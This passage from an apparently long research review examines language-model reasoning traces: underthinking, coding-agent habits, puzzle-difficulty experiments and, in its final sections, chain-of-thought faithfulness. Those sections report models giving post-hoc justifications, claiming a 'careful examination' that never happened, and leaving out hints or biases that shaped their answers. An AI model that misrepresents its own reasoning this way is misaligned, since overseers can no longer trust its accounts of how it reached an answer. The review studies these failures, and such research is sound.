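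Using phrases like "alternatively" to detect underthinking also catches justified switches. Half of the switches this method would flag left a branch that could no longer succeed. Wang and colleagues filtered out phrases that signalled no real change of approach, but this doesn't separate justified switches from premature ones. Human annotators confirmed only 32% of the steps ARBOR flagged as underthinking, compared with 27% for the phrase-based method, partly because the text seldom shows whether a branch was still worth pursuing.

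The habits therefore persist in later models, at least those similar to DeepSeek-R1. *SteadyThought* (2026) also treats underthinking as a current problem in Qwen3-8B, and Marjanović and colleagues report that Qwen3 reasons much as DeepSeek-R1 does on mathematics. They found a very different pattern in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, so not every reasoning model follows the routine. The leading proprietary models generally return only summaries of their reasoning, so there is little to analyze with these methods.

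*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) is one of the few analyses here that address surface cues. It examines models trained on a mixture of straightforward solutions and traces full of backtracking. Whether such a model reasons straight through or backtracks repeatedly correlates with irrelevant words in the question, not with the structure of the problem. Starting the trace with "Let" instead of "To" can also change its length, structure and accuracy. This is some of the best evidence that a cue can trigger a strategy in a reasoning model, though it comes from small models (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) that learned to reason by imitating larger ones.

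### Coding agents

The largest collections from the past year record what coding agents do. A coding agent is a language model running in software, called a scaffold or framework, that lets it search files, edit code and run tests. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) analysed 143,209 runs covering 117 models and 125 combinations of model, scaffold and settings. They used fixed rules to sort each action into one of ten categories, such as searching, reading a file or running a test. When at least five of six language models agreed on an action's category, the rules gave the same category 82% of the time. The researchers did not examine the reasoning text, so their findings are about what the agents did.

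Such habits clearly exist. The researchers described each combination by eight numbers, including the share of its actions spent exploring and how often it stopped without checking its work. They then split the code repositories in half and tried to recognise each combination in one half from its profile in the other. They identified the right one of 111 combinations 85% of the time, compared with 0.9% for guessing. Some of this accuracy may be due to the combinations having attempted different tasks. However, a smaller comparison of 16 combinations on the same 111 tasks in five programming languages gave 90%, compared with 6% for guessing.

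These are defaults in the sense that an agent works in a recognisable way on very different code, but models don't all share one strategy. Badertdinov and Golubev compared 60 pairs of agents that used the same scaffold and solved almost the same share of tasks. Every pair differed reliably on at least two of six measures of how the agents worked.

The habits also depend on the settings. When the researchers raised Claude Opus 4.8 from low to very high reasoning effort within one scaffold, its actions per task rose from 31 to 54, and the share of runs in which it inspected its workspace after the last edit rose from 13% to 67%. A model's apparent tendency to skip checking its work may therefore result from its settings.

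Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, analysed 64,380 runs from 126 combinations of model and framework on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. They found that the connection between a given habit and success often differs from one combination to another. Runs with fewer errors along the way were more likely to fix the bug in 47 combinations and less likely in 48. An error can mean that an agent is lost, or that it is testing its changes and learning from the failures.

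A few signs were more stable. In at least 88% of combinations, successful runs were shorter, returned less often to earlier work and had lower entropy, meaning the agent's actions varied less. Difficult bugs probably cause both long, varied runs and failure, so this pattern may not mean that variety hurts. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites Mehtiyev and Assunção's study of 9,374 runs, in which the link between length and failure reversed once they controlled for difficulty. Difficulty could also explain the extra tokens and switches that Wang and colleagues found in wrong answers.

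### Medicine and law

Samples outside mathematics and code are much smaller. In *Clinical Reasoning Graphs*, Patel (2026) used 750 traces from five models on 50 published cases to test whether models reason alike about similar patients, as experienced doctors are thought to do. GPT-5.4 turned each trace into a graph that links findings to the diagnoses they support or count against. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between graphs was 0.475 for clinically similar cases and 0.472 for dissimilar ones.

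The models appear to follow one routine whatever the illness, but the measure behind this finding depends almost entirely on the graphs' general form, which was nearly the same everywhere. Two of the three prompts also told the models to work in set phases. The part of the measure that compares medical content was so unreliable that two graphs extracted from the same trace scored only 0.43. The study gives reason to doubt that the models have stable schemas for particular kinds of disease, but its results don't show whether the routine is a model's own or one that the prompt or the graph format imposed.

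*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) tested 17 models for named shortcuts in how they seek information about a patient. It found errors in 89 of 1,008 evaluations. The most common were search satisficing (stopping the search once something turns up), premature closure (settling on a diagnosis too soon) and anchoring (sticking to a first impression). These are heuristics in Tversky and Kahneman's sense, but with errors in only 8.8% of evaluations, they were exceptions. The error rate ranged from 1.7% for the best models (about one error each) to 26.7% for Qwen3 Next 80B.

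*BenGER* (2026) examines models' finished answers to problems in German law. Open-weight models often wrote well-formed answers that relied on the wrong legal rules, while the strongest models tended to write long but shallow answers. Well-formed answers based on the wrong rules are what one would expect from a model following a routine, but the answers alone don't show how the model chose those rules.

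### Where the labels decide the result

ThinkARM's average curves, the plan in DeepSeek-R1's traces and the profiles of coding agents all suggest that models have habits that carry over from one problem to the next. The analyses agree most on this point, but they also agree that models explore more and change approach more often on harder mathematics. The 28-element study reports that models use a smaller repertoire on ill-structured problems. This is consistent with both findings, because the mathematical problems vary in difficulty but are all well-structured.

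Whether models are rigid or restless depends a good deal on the unit of analysis. A model might try algebra on a problem, write "alternatively", try a diagram, write "alternatively" again and return to the same algebra. Wang and colleagues would count three thoughts in that trace, and the model may have abandoned a good one. Marjanović and colleagues would classify the return to algebra as rumination. Under ARBOR, the assessment would depend entirely on whether the algebra could have worked. The 28-element study would give the trace a 2 for forward chaining, meaning it is clearly present, which is the same score a trace would get for using algebra once and stopping.

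The labels may also explain an apparent contradiction about how models begin. ThinkARM finds analysis before implementation, while the 28-element study finds that models most often start constructing a solution before representing the problem. The sentence "7 divides the product but not the first factor, so it must divide the second" is analysis in ThinkARM because it examines the structure of the problem, but it also derives a new fact from given ones, which is forward chaining. ThinkARM assigns each sentence only one label, whereas labels in the 28-element study can overlap.

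The choice of labeller matters even when the categories are fixed. *GRACE* (2026) reports that one model's critiques classed 25.7% of inference errors as "reversed reasoning", while another model's classed 13.3% that way. Human annotators also disagree. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) reports that pairs of annotators labelling traces reached a kappa of only 0.29 for a reasoning model and 0.15 for a non-reasoning one, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A different scheme raised the reasoning model's figure to 0.48. In *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (2026), law students marking errors in answers about Vietnamese law reached 0.72. People seem to agree more easily that an answer cites the wrong article than on what kind of thinking a sentence represents. Applying ThinkARM's labels and the 28 elements to the same traces could easily show how much of the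 disagreement about openings comes from the traces rather than the labelling schemes.

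## Experiments that make the same task harder

The 28-element study compares algorithmic problems with dilemmas, which changes the difficulty, the subject and the grading at once. To isolate the effect of difficulty, researchers take one task and make it harder step by step. They add disks to a puzzle, put more steps between the question and the answer, or alter a maths problem so that the usual method fails. Models make more errors on the harder versions. Their traces usually get longer too, until the task is well beyond the model's ability, but there is little sign that their strategies become simpler.

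### Distance from the answer

In their 2024 experiments with stories about apples, Aoki and colleagues varied difficulty within a single problem. They defined the distance $d$ as the smallest number of steps the model still needs to reach the answer. In the story about Peggy, Walter and Judy, $d$ starts at 3 and falls by one with each useful step. Working out how many apples Judy's mother has leaves $d$ unchanged.

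Their five-step experiment, in which models had to continue a correct partial solution, starts at $d = 5$. At each stage, two premises mentioned the person from the previous step, so both looked like natural continuations, but only one led towards the answer. The other also carried a surface cue: either it shared a name with the question or it came first in the text. The score is the share of choices that went to the wrong premise,

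$$r = \frac{\text{wrong premise chosen}}{\text{wrong premise chosen} + \text{right premise chosen}},$$

so a model that chose between the two at random would score 0.5. Far from the answer, where the models chose wrongly most often, they typically scored above 0.5, which means that they did worse than a coin toss. The researchers left out the last step because there the right premise shares a name with the question, so following the cue gives the correct choice.

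Aoki and colleagues conclude that models can plan only a few steps ahead and rely on cues when the remaining path is longer than that. But a model close to the answer also has more of the correct solution in its context, and therefore more examples of skipping a tempting premise, which could explain the same result. Comparing steps that are equally far from the answer in short and long problems could separate the two explanations.

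The cues didn't work on every model. Putting an irrelevant premise first in the artificial problems raised GPT-3.5's use of it from 21% to 49% of cases, but GPT-4 never used it in either position. The researchers also tested whether models avoid premises that contain the word "not". Adding the word to the irrelevant premise reduced Llama 2's use of it from 43% to 15% on school word problems, but increased it from 33% to 42% on the artificial problems.

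Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on current reasoning models, though later work is relevant to parts of it. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports that the first step of a trace strongly affects whether the final answer is right, and that early errors can be very harmful. Following surface cues early in a trace would therefore be harmful if models still do it, but the paper's experiments don't show whether such cues cause the early errors.

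*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) comes closer, because its puzzles vary the share of relevant statements separately from the total number of statements. It measures efficiency by combining accuracy with the number of tokens used. Models were often most efficient at an intermediate share of relevant statements, because more relevant statements also mean more changes to track. If irrelevant statements were the main obstacle, efficiency should have risen steadily with the relevant share. Increasing the total number of statements, which ranged from 20 to 250, reduced efficiency most.

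The same puzzles also vary in how many people and attributes they involve. Efficiency drops steeply between trivial and non-trivial settings and then declines more slowly. The paper suggests that many models adopt a broadly similar strategy once they have to track what is going on. That would be a default strategy in the sense used here, but similar curves are indirect evidence for it, because models could reason quite differently and still lose efficiency at the same rate.

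### Puzzles that grow

The best-known experiment of this kind comes from Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles whose size they could increase while keeping the rules the same:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves.
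- In Checker Jumping, $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers swap sides along a row with one empty space. This takes at least $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves.
- In River Crossing, $n$ actors and their $n$ agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be in the presence of another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern and can move only the top block of a stack.

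A program checked every move. The researchers mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which share the same underlying model. They analysed 25 responses per model at each task size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens per response.

On small puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero on large ones.

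The reasoning models wrote longer traces as the puzzles grew, but close to the size at which their accuracy collapsed, they began to write shorter ones, although most of the models were far below their token limits. The drop was largest in OpenAI's o3-mini and smaller in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This is the clearest case in which making the same task harder leads to shorter traces.

Shojaee and colleagues then extracted the solutions that Claude tried in its traces. With up to four disks in the Tower of Hanoi, Claude often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. With five to seven disks, correct solutions tended to come later. With eight or more, almost no solutions were correct, and Claude often stuck to an early wrong attempt until it ran out of tokens.

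The models stuck to an early answer, which doesn't necessarily mean they stuck to a default strategy. The researchers didn't label the kinds of reasoning in the traces, so a model might have kept the same wrong list of moves while checking it in several ways.

In a further test, the researchers put a complete algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so the model only had to carry it out. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The same happened with Checker Jumping. If the models had failed mainly because they chose a poor strategy, giving them a good one should have helped. The results suggest that they had trouble executing a long procedure, though they may instead have ignored the algorithm and continued in their own way.

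### Output limits and impossible crossings

Critics replied within days. The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* by Lawsen (2025), who credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen points out that River Crossing has no solution for more than five pairs when the boat holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues had tested six or more pairs and counted every response as a failure, so the objection invalidates those results.

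Lawsen also argued that the models ran into limits on output length, or stopped because they expected to. Some wrote that they were cutting the list of moves short "to avoid making this too long". By Lawsen's estimate each move takes about 10 tokens, so a limit of 64,000 tokens allows

$$\log_2\!\left(\frac{64{,}000}{10}\right) \approx 12.6,$$

or 12 disks. This counts against the objection as much as for it. Eight disks need only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, and most models had already collapsed before nine. Lawsen acknowledges the gap and attributes it to models that misjudge how much room they have.

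Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, instead of a list of 32,767 moves. Almost all of the programs worked, and the responses took fewer than 5,000 tokens. The test had too few trials to estimate the success rate precisely, and the models may have remembered the solution, which is a standard programming exercise. Still, a model that can write the program has access to the right strategy, whether or not it could have discovered it.

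The revised *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) drops River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. Its appendix points out that models fail long before any limit could matter. In Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, the first illegal or wrong move typically comes around move 40. In River Crossing, most models already collapse with three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves to solve.

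Another experiment tested whether randomness in choosing each token caused the collapse. Without randomness, DeepSeek-R1 collapsed at eight disks. With the usual randomness, it solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine, so randomness helped slightly.

Another possible explanation is that the models keep the same strategy and the same error rate, and longer solutions simply offer more chances to go wrong. If a model gets each move right with probability $q$, it solves a puzzle with $n$ disks with probability $q^{\,2^n-1}$. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks. Suppose that means 95%. The same $q$ then predicts for eight disks

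$$0.95^{255/31} \approx 0.66.$$

Claude's attempts at that size were almost all wrong, so errors accumulating at a constant rate explain only part of the collapse. Individual moves also become less reliable as the puzzle grows. Oddly, Claude made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but made its first error before move 50 with 12.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they kept each response short by asking for only a few moves at a time, starting from the position reached so far. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Output length therefore isn't the whole explanation, though a model that gets only the current position also has to work out its place in the overall plan each time.

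The model also used more tokens per request as the puzzle grew, then fewer once the puzzle was too large for it to solve. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that the model implicitly recognises when it can't solve a puzzle. But failure doesn't always shorten the reasoning. In their other experiment, two copies of the model worked on the puzzle in a dialogue. They struggled from four disks onwards but kept using many tokens, often moving disks back and forth without making progress.

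The River Crossing results changed greatly once the researchers used only solvable versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably moved 100 pairs with a boat for four. This puzzle is long but easy because a routine solves it: two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until the last two pairs cross. Each round trip moves one pair, so the solution takes $2 \times 98 + 1 = 197$ crossings. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three, which allow much less freedom. These took the most tokens and had the lowest success rates.

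The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, both across puzzles and within a single puzzle. Gemini also had little trouble with the river-crossing puzzle with three pairs and a two-person boat, the size at which most of the models Apple tested had failed. Even after accounting for the objections, the 2025 models' performance did collapse on the Tower of Hanoi, but this does not show a general limit on reasoning.

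It isn't clear where today's models would collapse. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) tests Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models of the same period on the Tower of Hanoi with up to eight disks. Nobody appears to have published results on these puzzles for the leading models of 2026, so eight disks may not be a fixed limit.

### Whether models think longer on easy tasks

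*When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines effort outside these puzzles. Its main result is nearly the opposite of the headline on The Decoder's article about the research, *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones*.

The headline fits the paper's opening example. DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 300 more tokens when it had to square a number than when it had to compute a sum and then square it. Its accuracy was also 12.5% lower on the squaring question. (The Decoder's text attributes the lower accuracy to the combined question, which reverses the finding.)

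Zhang and colleagues wrote 40 questions in mathematics, science, language and code, and made 30 increasingly difficult versions of each. In one matrix problem, version 1 applies an update rule once, version 2 twice, and version 30 thirty times. They then measured how closely the order of the versions matched their order by trace length. Most of the ten models produced longer traces for harder versions. The exception, also reported by The Decoder, was the smallest, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that produced longer traces for the easier versions of the language questions.

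This is a fairly weak test of whether a model adjusts its effort sensibly, because writing out thirty matrix updates takes more text than writing out one. A model could pass by repeating the same step, without estimating how hard the problem is.

All ten models failed a second test, which used 250 pairs of unrelated maths problems. If a model spends 1,000 tokens on one problem and 2,000 on another, Zhang and colleagues expect it to spend about 3,000 when both appear in one prompt. Writing $C$ for the average trace length, $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the two problems and $x_{12}$ for the pair, they measured

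$$\frac{\sum \left|C(x_{12}) - \big(C(x_1) + C(x_2)\big)\right|}{\sum \big(C(x_1) + C(x_2)\big)},$$

where a perfectly additive model would score 0. The deviations were large. However, the formula treats 1,000 tokens too many the same as 1,000 too few, so a bad score doesn't mean that a model thought less about the harder prompt.

Other measurements also show that traces usually get longer as problems get harder. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), all four models wrote longer traces for harder problems in MATH-500, a collection of competition problems sorted into five difficulty levels. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) finds the same in small trained models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. At the hardest level, the grading program could not read an answer in 18.1% of the smaller model's responses. These responses were not especially short, so the model seems to have failed to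 keep to the format rather than stopped early.

A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), nevertheless concludes that models write disproportionately long reasoning for simple problems and reason inadequately about complex ones. Reasoning is too long when it exceeds what the problem needs, so a model can waste most of its reasoning on an easy problem and still write far more on a hard one. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* measured how much of each correct trace was redundant. The redundant share was largest on the easiest problems and fell with difficulty in all four models, though it was still substantial at the hardest level.

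The effect of longer reasoning also depends on how hard the question is. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compares shorter and longer responses to the same question. Length made little difference on easy questions, which the models nearly always got right, or on the hardest, which they nearly always got wrong. It mattered on questions they solved some of the time, where accuracy was highest at or slightly below the average length of a correct response. If this also holds for the Tower of Hanoi, the models that wrote less after the collapse may have lost very little accuracy by doing so.

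People and models can respond differently to a problem they are failing to solve. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compares the two on the same tasks. Models wrote longer traces on the visual puzzles that took people longer, so by that measure both found the same puzzles hard. But among attempts at the same puzzle, people spent longer on the ones they got right, while models wrote longer traces when they failed. This suggests that people often give up and models keep going. On a relational reasoning task, however, successful attempts were longer in both groups.

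*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) describes a similar pattern in questions about what people know and believe. Wrong answers clustered among extremely long responses, most clearly on the most complex of three question sets. The sets contain different questions, so complexity may not be the only reason the pattern varied between them.

### When the familiar method stops working

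A large Tower of Hanoi puzzle needs the same strategy as a small one, so a model that always uses its default strategy will do well on it as long as it avoids mistakes. Making the puzzle larger therefore can't show whether the model would change strategy when it needed to. *SHAPE of Thinking* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses problems that do require a change of strategy.

One experiment used 115 hard competition problems from MATH-Perturb, a collection that contains two altered versions of each. Both look almost the same as the original, but the "simple" version can be solved by the same method, while the "hard" version needs a different one. In an invented example, the original problem asks for the smallest value of $x^2 - 6x + 11$ for positive $x$, which is 2 because the expression equals $(x-3)^2 + 2$. Completing the square also works for $x^2 - 8x + 20$, but not for $x^3 - 6x +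 11$, which needs calculus or a suitable inequality. The simple version isn't easier than the original, so the experiment compares two kinds of change rather than steps on a scale from easy to hard.

Song and colleagues divided each trace into stretches that each serve a single purpose, and labelled each stretch with whichever of eleven families of heuristics it used. The heuristics are of the kind Pólya described and include splitting a problem into cases, working backwards, trying particular numbers and checking. Routine arithmetic gets no label. In their example, a solver has to find how many chickens and rabbits there are among 120 animals with 328 legs. Setting up two equations counts as introducing symbols, trying 0, 1 and 2 rabbits counts as exploring particular cases, and remarking that this will take too long counts as looking back.

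Each trace then has a profile, which gives each family's share of all the heuristic labels. To compare the profiles $P$ and $Q$ of two traces, the researchers used the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$D(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_h P(h)\log_2\frac{P(h)}{M(h)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_h Q(h)\log_2\frac{Q(h)}{M(h)}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q),$$

which is 0 for identical profiles and 1 for profiles with no family in common.

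In all six models, the profiles changed more on the hard versions than on the simple ones. If the models had kept to the familiar method, the two changes should have been about the same size. For Qwen3-8B, the average divergence from the original was 0.043 on the simple versions and 0.066 on the hard ones. The table gives the difference between these two averages, with 95% confidence intervals, for the four models that the researchers checked most closely. Two language models, Grok-4.1-Fast and Qwen3.5-27B, labelled the same traces separately.

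| Model | Correct on original, simple, hard (%) | Extra shift on hard versions (Grok's labels) | Extra shift on hard versions (Qwen's labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 96, 94, 84 | 0.022 (0.014 to 0.032) | 0.024 (0.014 to 0.035) |
| Qwen3-32B | 92, 90, 76 | 0.022 (0.014 to 0.031) | 0.021 (0.009 to 0.032) |
| Nemotron-Cascade-8B | 92, 95, 71 | 0.023 (0.014 to 0.032) | 0.019 (0.008 to 0.029) |
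| Olmo-3-7B-Think-RLVR | 97, 94, 76 | 0.023 (0.015 to 0.032) | 0.022 (0.012 to 0.033) |

All eight intervals lie above zero, so the direction of the result doesn't depend on which of the two models did the labelling. The two models' profiles for the same trace were also very similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956, where 1 means identical proportions. This measure compares only proportions, so it can be high even when the models label different sentences as checks. Grok's labels reached an F1 score of 77%, a measure that penalises both missing and superfluous labels, when compared with labels that four of the researchers had agreed on for 48 traces.

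The extra shift is consistent but small. If a trace uses only two families in equal shares, a change to 75% and 25% gives a divergence of 0.049, and a change to 80% and 20% gives 0.073. The difference between Qwen3-8B's response to the simple versions and its response to the hard ones is roughly that size.

Models that got fewer problems right didn't necessarily shift less. Qwen2.5-7B, an older model with some training in reasoning, got 58.3% of the simple versions right but only 31.3% of the hard ones, while its average divergence rose from 0.152 to 0.253. Some of the extra shift may therefore come from failure itself. A model that gets stuck on a hard version may backtrack and check more, which would change its profile even if it never found a suitable method. Comparing only the correct traces would help settle this.

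The shift was already visible in the first five stretches of each trace, so it can't all come from a struggle at the end. This is evidence that models don't open every problem in the same way, at least in mathematics. But they could adjust their openings and still apply a familiar technique where it doesn't belong, a possibility Song and colleagues explicitly leave open.

### Simpler strategies, less effort or more errors

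The divergence between two profiles shows that a model's mix of heuristics changed, but not whether the new mix was simpler. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) provides some evidence on this by analysing how often various mental processes appear in traces relative to their length. On harder problems from the MATH collection, models generated hypotheses and organised information more often, though at least one other process became rarer. When solutions are labelled sentence by sentence, exploration also makes up a larger share of solutions to olympiad problems than of solutions to school problems. These increases suggest that models do not fall back on plain step-by-step derivation when mathematics gets harder.

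The evidence doesn't support the claim that rising difficulty makes strategies simpler. Several models from 2025 did reduce their effort, writing less on puzzles that were too large for them, but on most other tasks traces kept getting longer. Only the increase in errors appears almost everywhere, and in the Tower of Hanoi it appears even when the model has been told exactly what to do. The strongest remaining evidence that models fall back on something simpler comes from Aoki and colleagues, who found that models followed cues when they were far from the answer, but those models are now several generations old.

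All of these tasks have clear goals and checkable answers, but the narrowing of strategies was reported for ill-structured problems. An equivalent experiment for those problems would take one dilemma, such as who should get the last intensive-care bed, and add patients or conflicting duties while keeping the question and the grading the same.

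## Whether a trace shows the strategy the model used

The labels in these studies describe the text of a trace, but the claim that models have default strategies is usually about how they reach their answers. A model could retrieve from memory that a 64-player knockout tournament needs 63 matches and still write out 32 + 16 + 8 and so on. An annotator would label that trace forward chaining, even though the model didn't get its answer by adding up the rounds.

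A trace is faithful to the degree that it reflects the computation that produced the answer. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of unfaithful reasoning. In post-hoc reasoning, the model writes steps to justify an answer it already has. In a spurious reasoning chain, the steps look coherent but have no causal connection to the question or the answer.

The text of a trace can influence an answer without describing how the model reached it. Most experiments test only the influence, because researchers can change the text and see whether the answer changes.

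### Proofs with a missing step

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for "unfaithful illogical shortcuts", in which a model uses clearly invalid reasoning to reach an answer and presents that reasoning as sound. They used 215 problems from the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for North American undergraduates, and left out problems with easily guessed answers.

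The researchers kept only responses with the correct final answer, to avoid picking up ordinary mistakes. A language model identified the steps that the written argument depends on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then answered eight yes-or-no questions about each step, such as whether it makes an obviously invalid deduction and whether the response ever admits this. If all eight answers matched the pattern the researchers were looking for, they reviewed the response themselves.

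The researchers also ran a separate check on problems from the 2024 competition, published after the models' training data ended. One of these asks for which positive integers $n$ the equation

$$2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n$$

has a solution in positive integers. The answer is $n = 1$ only. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning off, found a solution for $n = 1$. For $n = 2$ it tried $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, which makes the left side 14, and 14 is not four times a whole number. It then claimed that a "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every $n \geq 2$, but the response contains no such examination.

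A real proof is short. For $n = 2$, the remainders on division by 3 show that $a$ and $c$ are multiples of 3, so $b$ must be too. Dividing all three by 3 gives a smaller solution, and repeating this would give ever-smaller solutions without end, which is impossible with positive integers. For $n \geq 3$, the same argument works with 2 in place of 3.

An annotator who believed the sentence about careful examination would label it verification. The rest of the response may still be accurate. The model may have tested one case and generalised from it, then falsely described this as careful examination. But the text can't show whether it did that or had the answer from the start.

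On the main set of 215 problems, the researchers confirmed shortcuts in all six models:

| Model | Correct responses | With a confirmed shortcut | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning on | 114 | 5 | 4.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off | 69 | 13 | 18.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 172 | 2 | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81 | 3 | 3.7% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 115 | 1 | 0.9% |
| Qwen 72B | 41 | 10 | 24.4% |

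The last two rates differ from the published 2.4% for QwQ and 8.7% for Qwen 72B. Arcuschin and colleagues seem to have divided each model's count by the other model's total. Elsewhere they give 51 correct responses for Qwen 72B, which would make its rate 19.6%.

The reasoning model has the lower rate in all three pairs. This was also true when Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced the original judge, but the rates were much higher, apparently because nobody had reviewed the flagged responses by hand. Sonnet 4.6 flagged 9.9% of DeepSeek-R1's correct responses and 34.8% of those from Claude with reasoning off.

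Claude could often recognise the flaw when asked. In separate conversations with reasoning off, it judged 17 of its 21 shortcut steps to be clearly illogical, compared with 88 of the other 1,240 steps. When Claude tried the 13 affected problems twice more, 17 of the 26 new responses contained a shortcut. The shortcut is therefore something like a default on these problems, and usually a bad one, since only five of those 17 responses reached the correct answer, compared with eight of the nine without a shortcut.

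### Leanings that the trace leaves out

Arcuschin and colleagues also asked 15 models, plus one without instruction training, 4,834 pairs of opposite questions. One pair concerned the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no in 198 of 200 responses. In one, it reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 responses. In one, it argued that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents.

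Either argument might seem sound on its own, and only comparing them reveals the leaning towards "no", which neither trace mentions. The researchers flagged a pair when the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least half and the error matched the model's general leaning towards yes or no on that kind of question. They flagged 13.5% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, but under 0.4% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small reasoning budget.

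Changing the order of the names may lead a model to recall different facts and so reach a wrong answer, but this can't explain all the cases. Among the eight models with at least 30 flagged pairs, the argument changed while the facts stayed the same in a median of 18% of those pairs.

In other experiments, researchers plant a hint in the prompt and check whether the trace mentions it. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that reasoning models mention these hints significantly more often than other models. But according to *Lie to Me* (2026), Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A trace that doesn't mention a hint is therefore poor evidence that the model ignored it.

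### Cutting the trace short

If a model's answer is fixed before it writes the trace, removing the trace shouldn't change the answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered traces in several ways and found that how much the answers depended on them varied widely between tasks, from heavily to very little. Larger, more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks.

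Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) ran a more systematic version of the test in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, using five open-weight reasoning models from the Qwen3 and gpt-oss families. They cut off each trace at 10% intervals, fed the partial trace back to the model, and forced it to answer immediately. The questions came from GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions with four options each) and MMLU-Pro (12,032 questions with up to ten options each).

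The models answered 31% to 42% of the GPQA questions correctly with no trace and 49% to 73% with the full trace. On MMLU-Pro, accuracy rose from 40–50% to 61–79%. Guessing among ten options would give 10%, so the models could already answer many of these questions before any reasoning.

A long trace might help simply because it is long, or because text in the style of reasoning prompts a better answer. To test this, Ballon and colleagues replaced the trace with other text of the same length:

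| Text in place of the trace | Change in accuracy from no trace (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The model's own trace | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |
| A trace for a different question | −18.4 to +3.0 |
| The model's own trace with its tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 |

Random tokens made little difference, which rules out length as the main cause. Traces for a different question, which have the right style but the wrong content, often made results worse. Shuffled tokens helped a little, perhaps because they still include words that point to the answer. Most of the benefit therefore comes from coherent content about the question.

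Incidental formatting can also affect the test's results. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell substantially between 90% and 100% of the trace because 27% of its traces contained a command for drawing a box around the answer, and that command made the model favour option A.

On average, accuracy rose throughout the trace, with the steepest gains in the last 40%. Sudden jumps at different points in different traces would produce the same smooth average, so it doesn't show that each answer formed gradually. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) reports such jumps. In the reasoning models tested, the answer often became stable in a single step, well before the reasoning ended, and the later steps left its probability unchanged. Stopping at that point shortened traces by up to 55% with a negligible effect on performance.

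Scalena and colleagues call the later steps epiphenomenal, meaning that they have no effect on the answer. But a genuine check that finds no error also leaves the answer unchanged. In the tennis example, adding the numbers a second time would not have changed the answer if the first total had been right. To show that checking is only for display, one would have to insert an error and see whether the model catches it.

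The test by Ballon and colleagues shows that the content of a trace helps the model answer. They say that it does not measure faithfulness. A trace could help the model without accurately recording its computation.

### Finding the answer inside the network

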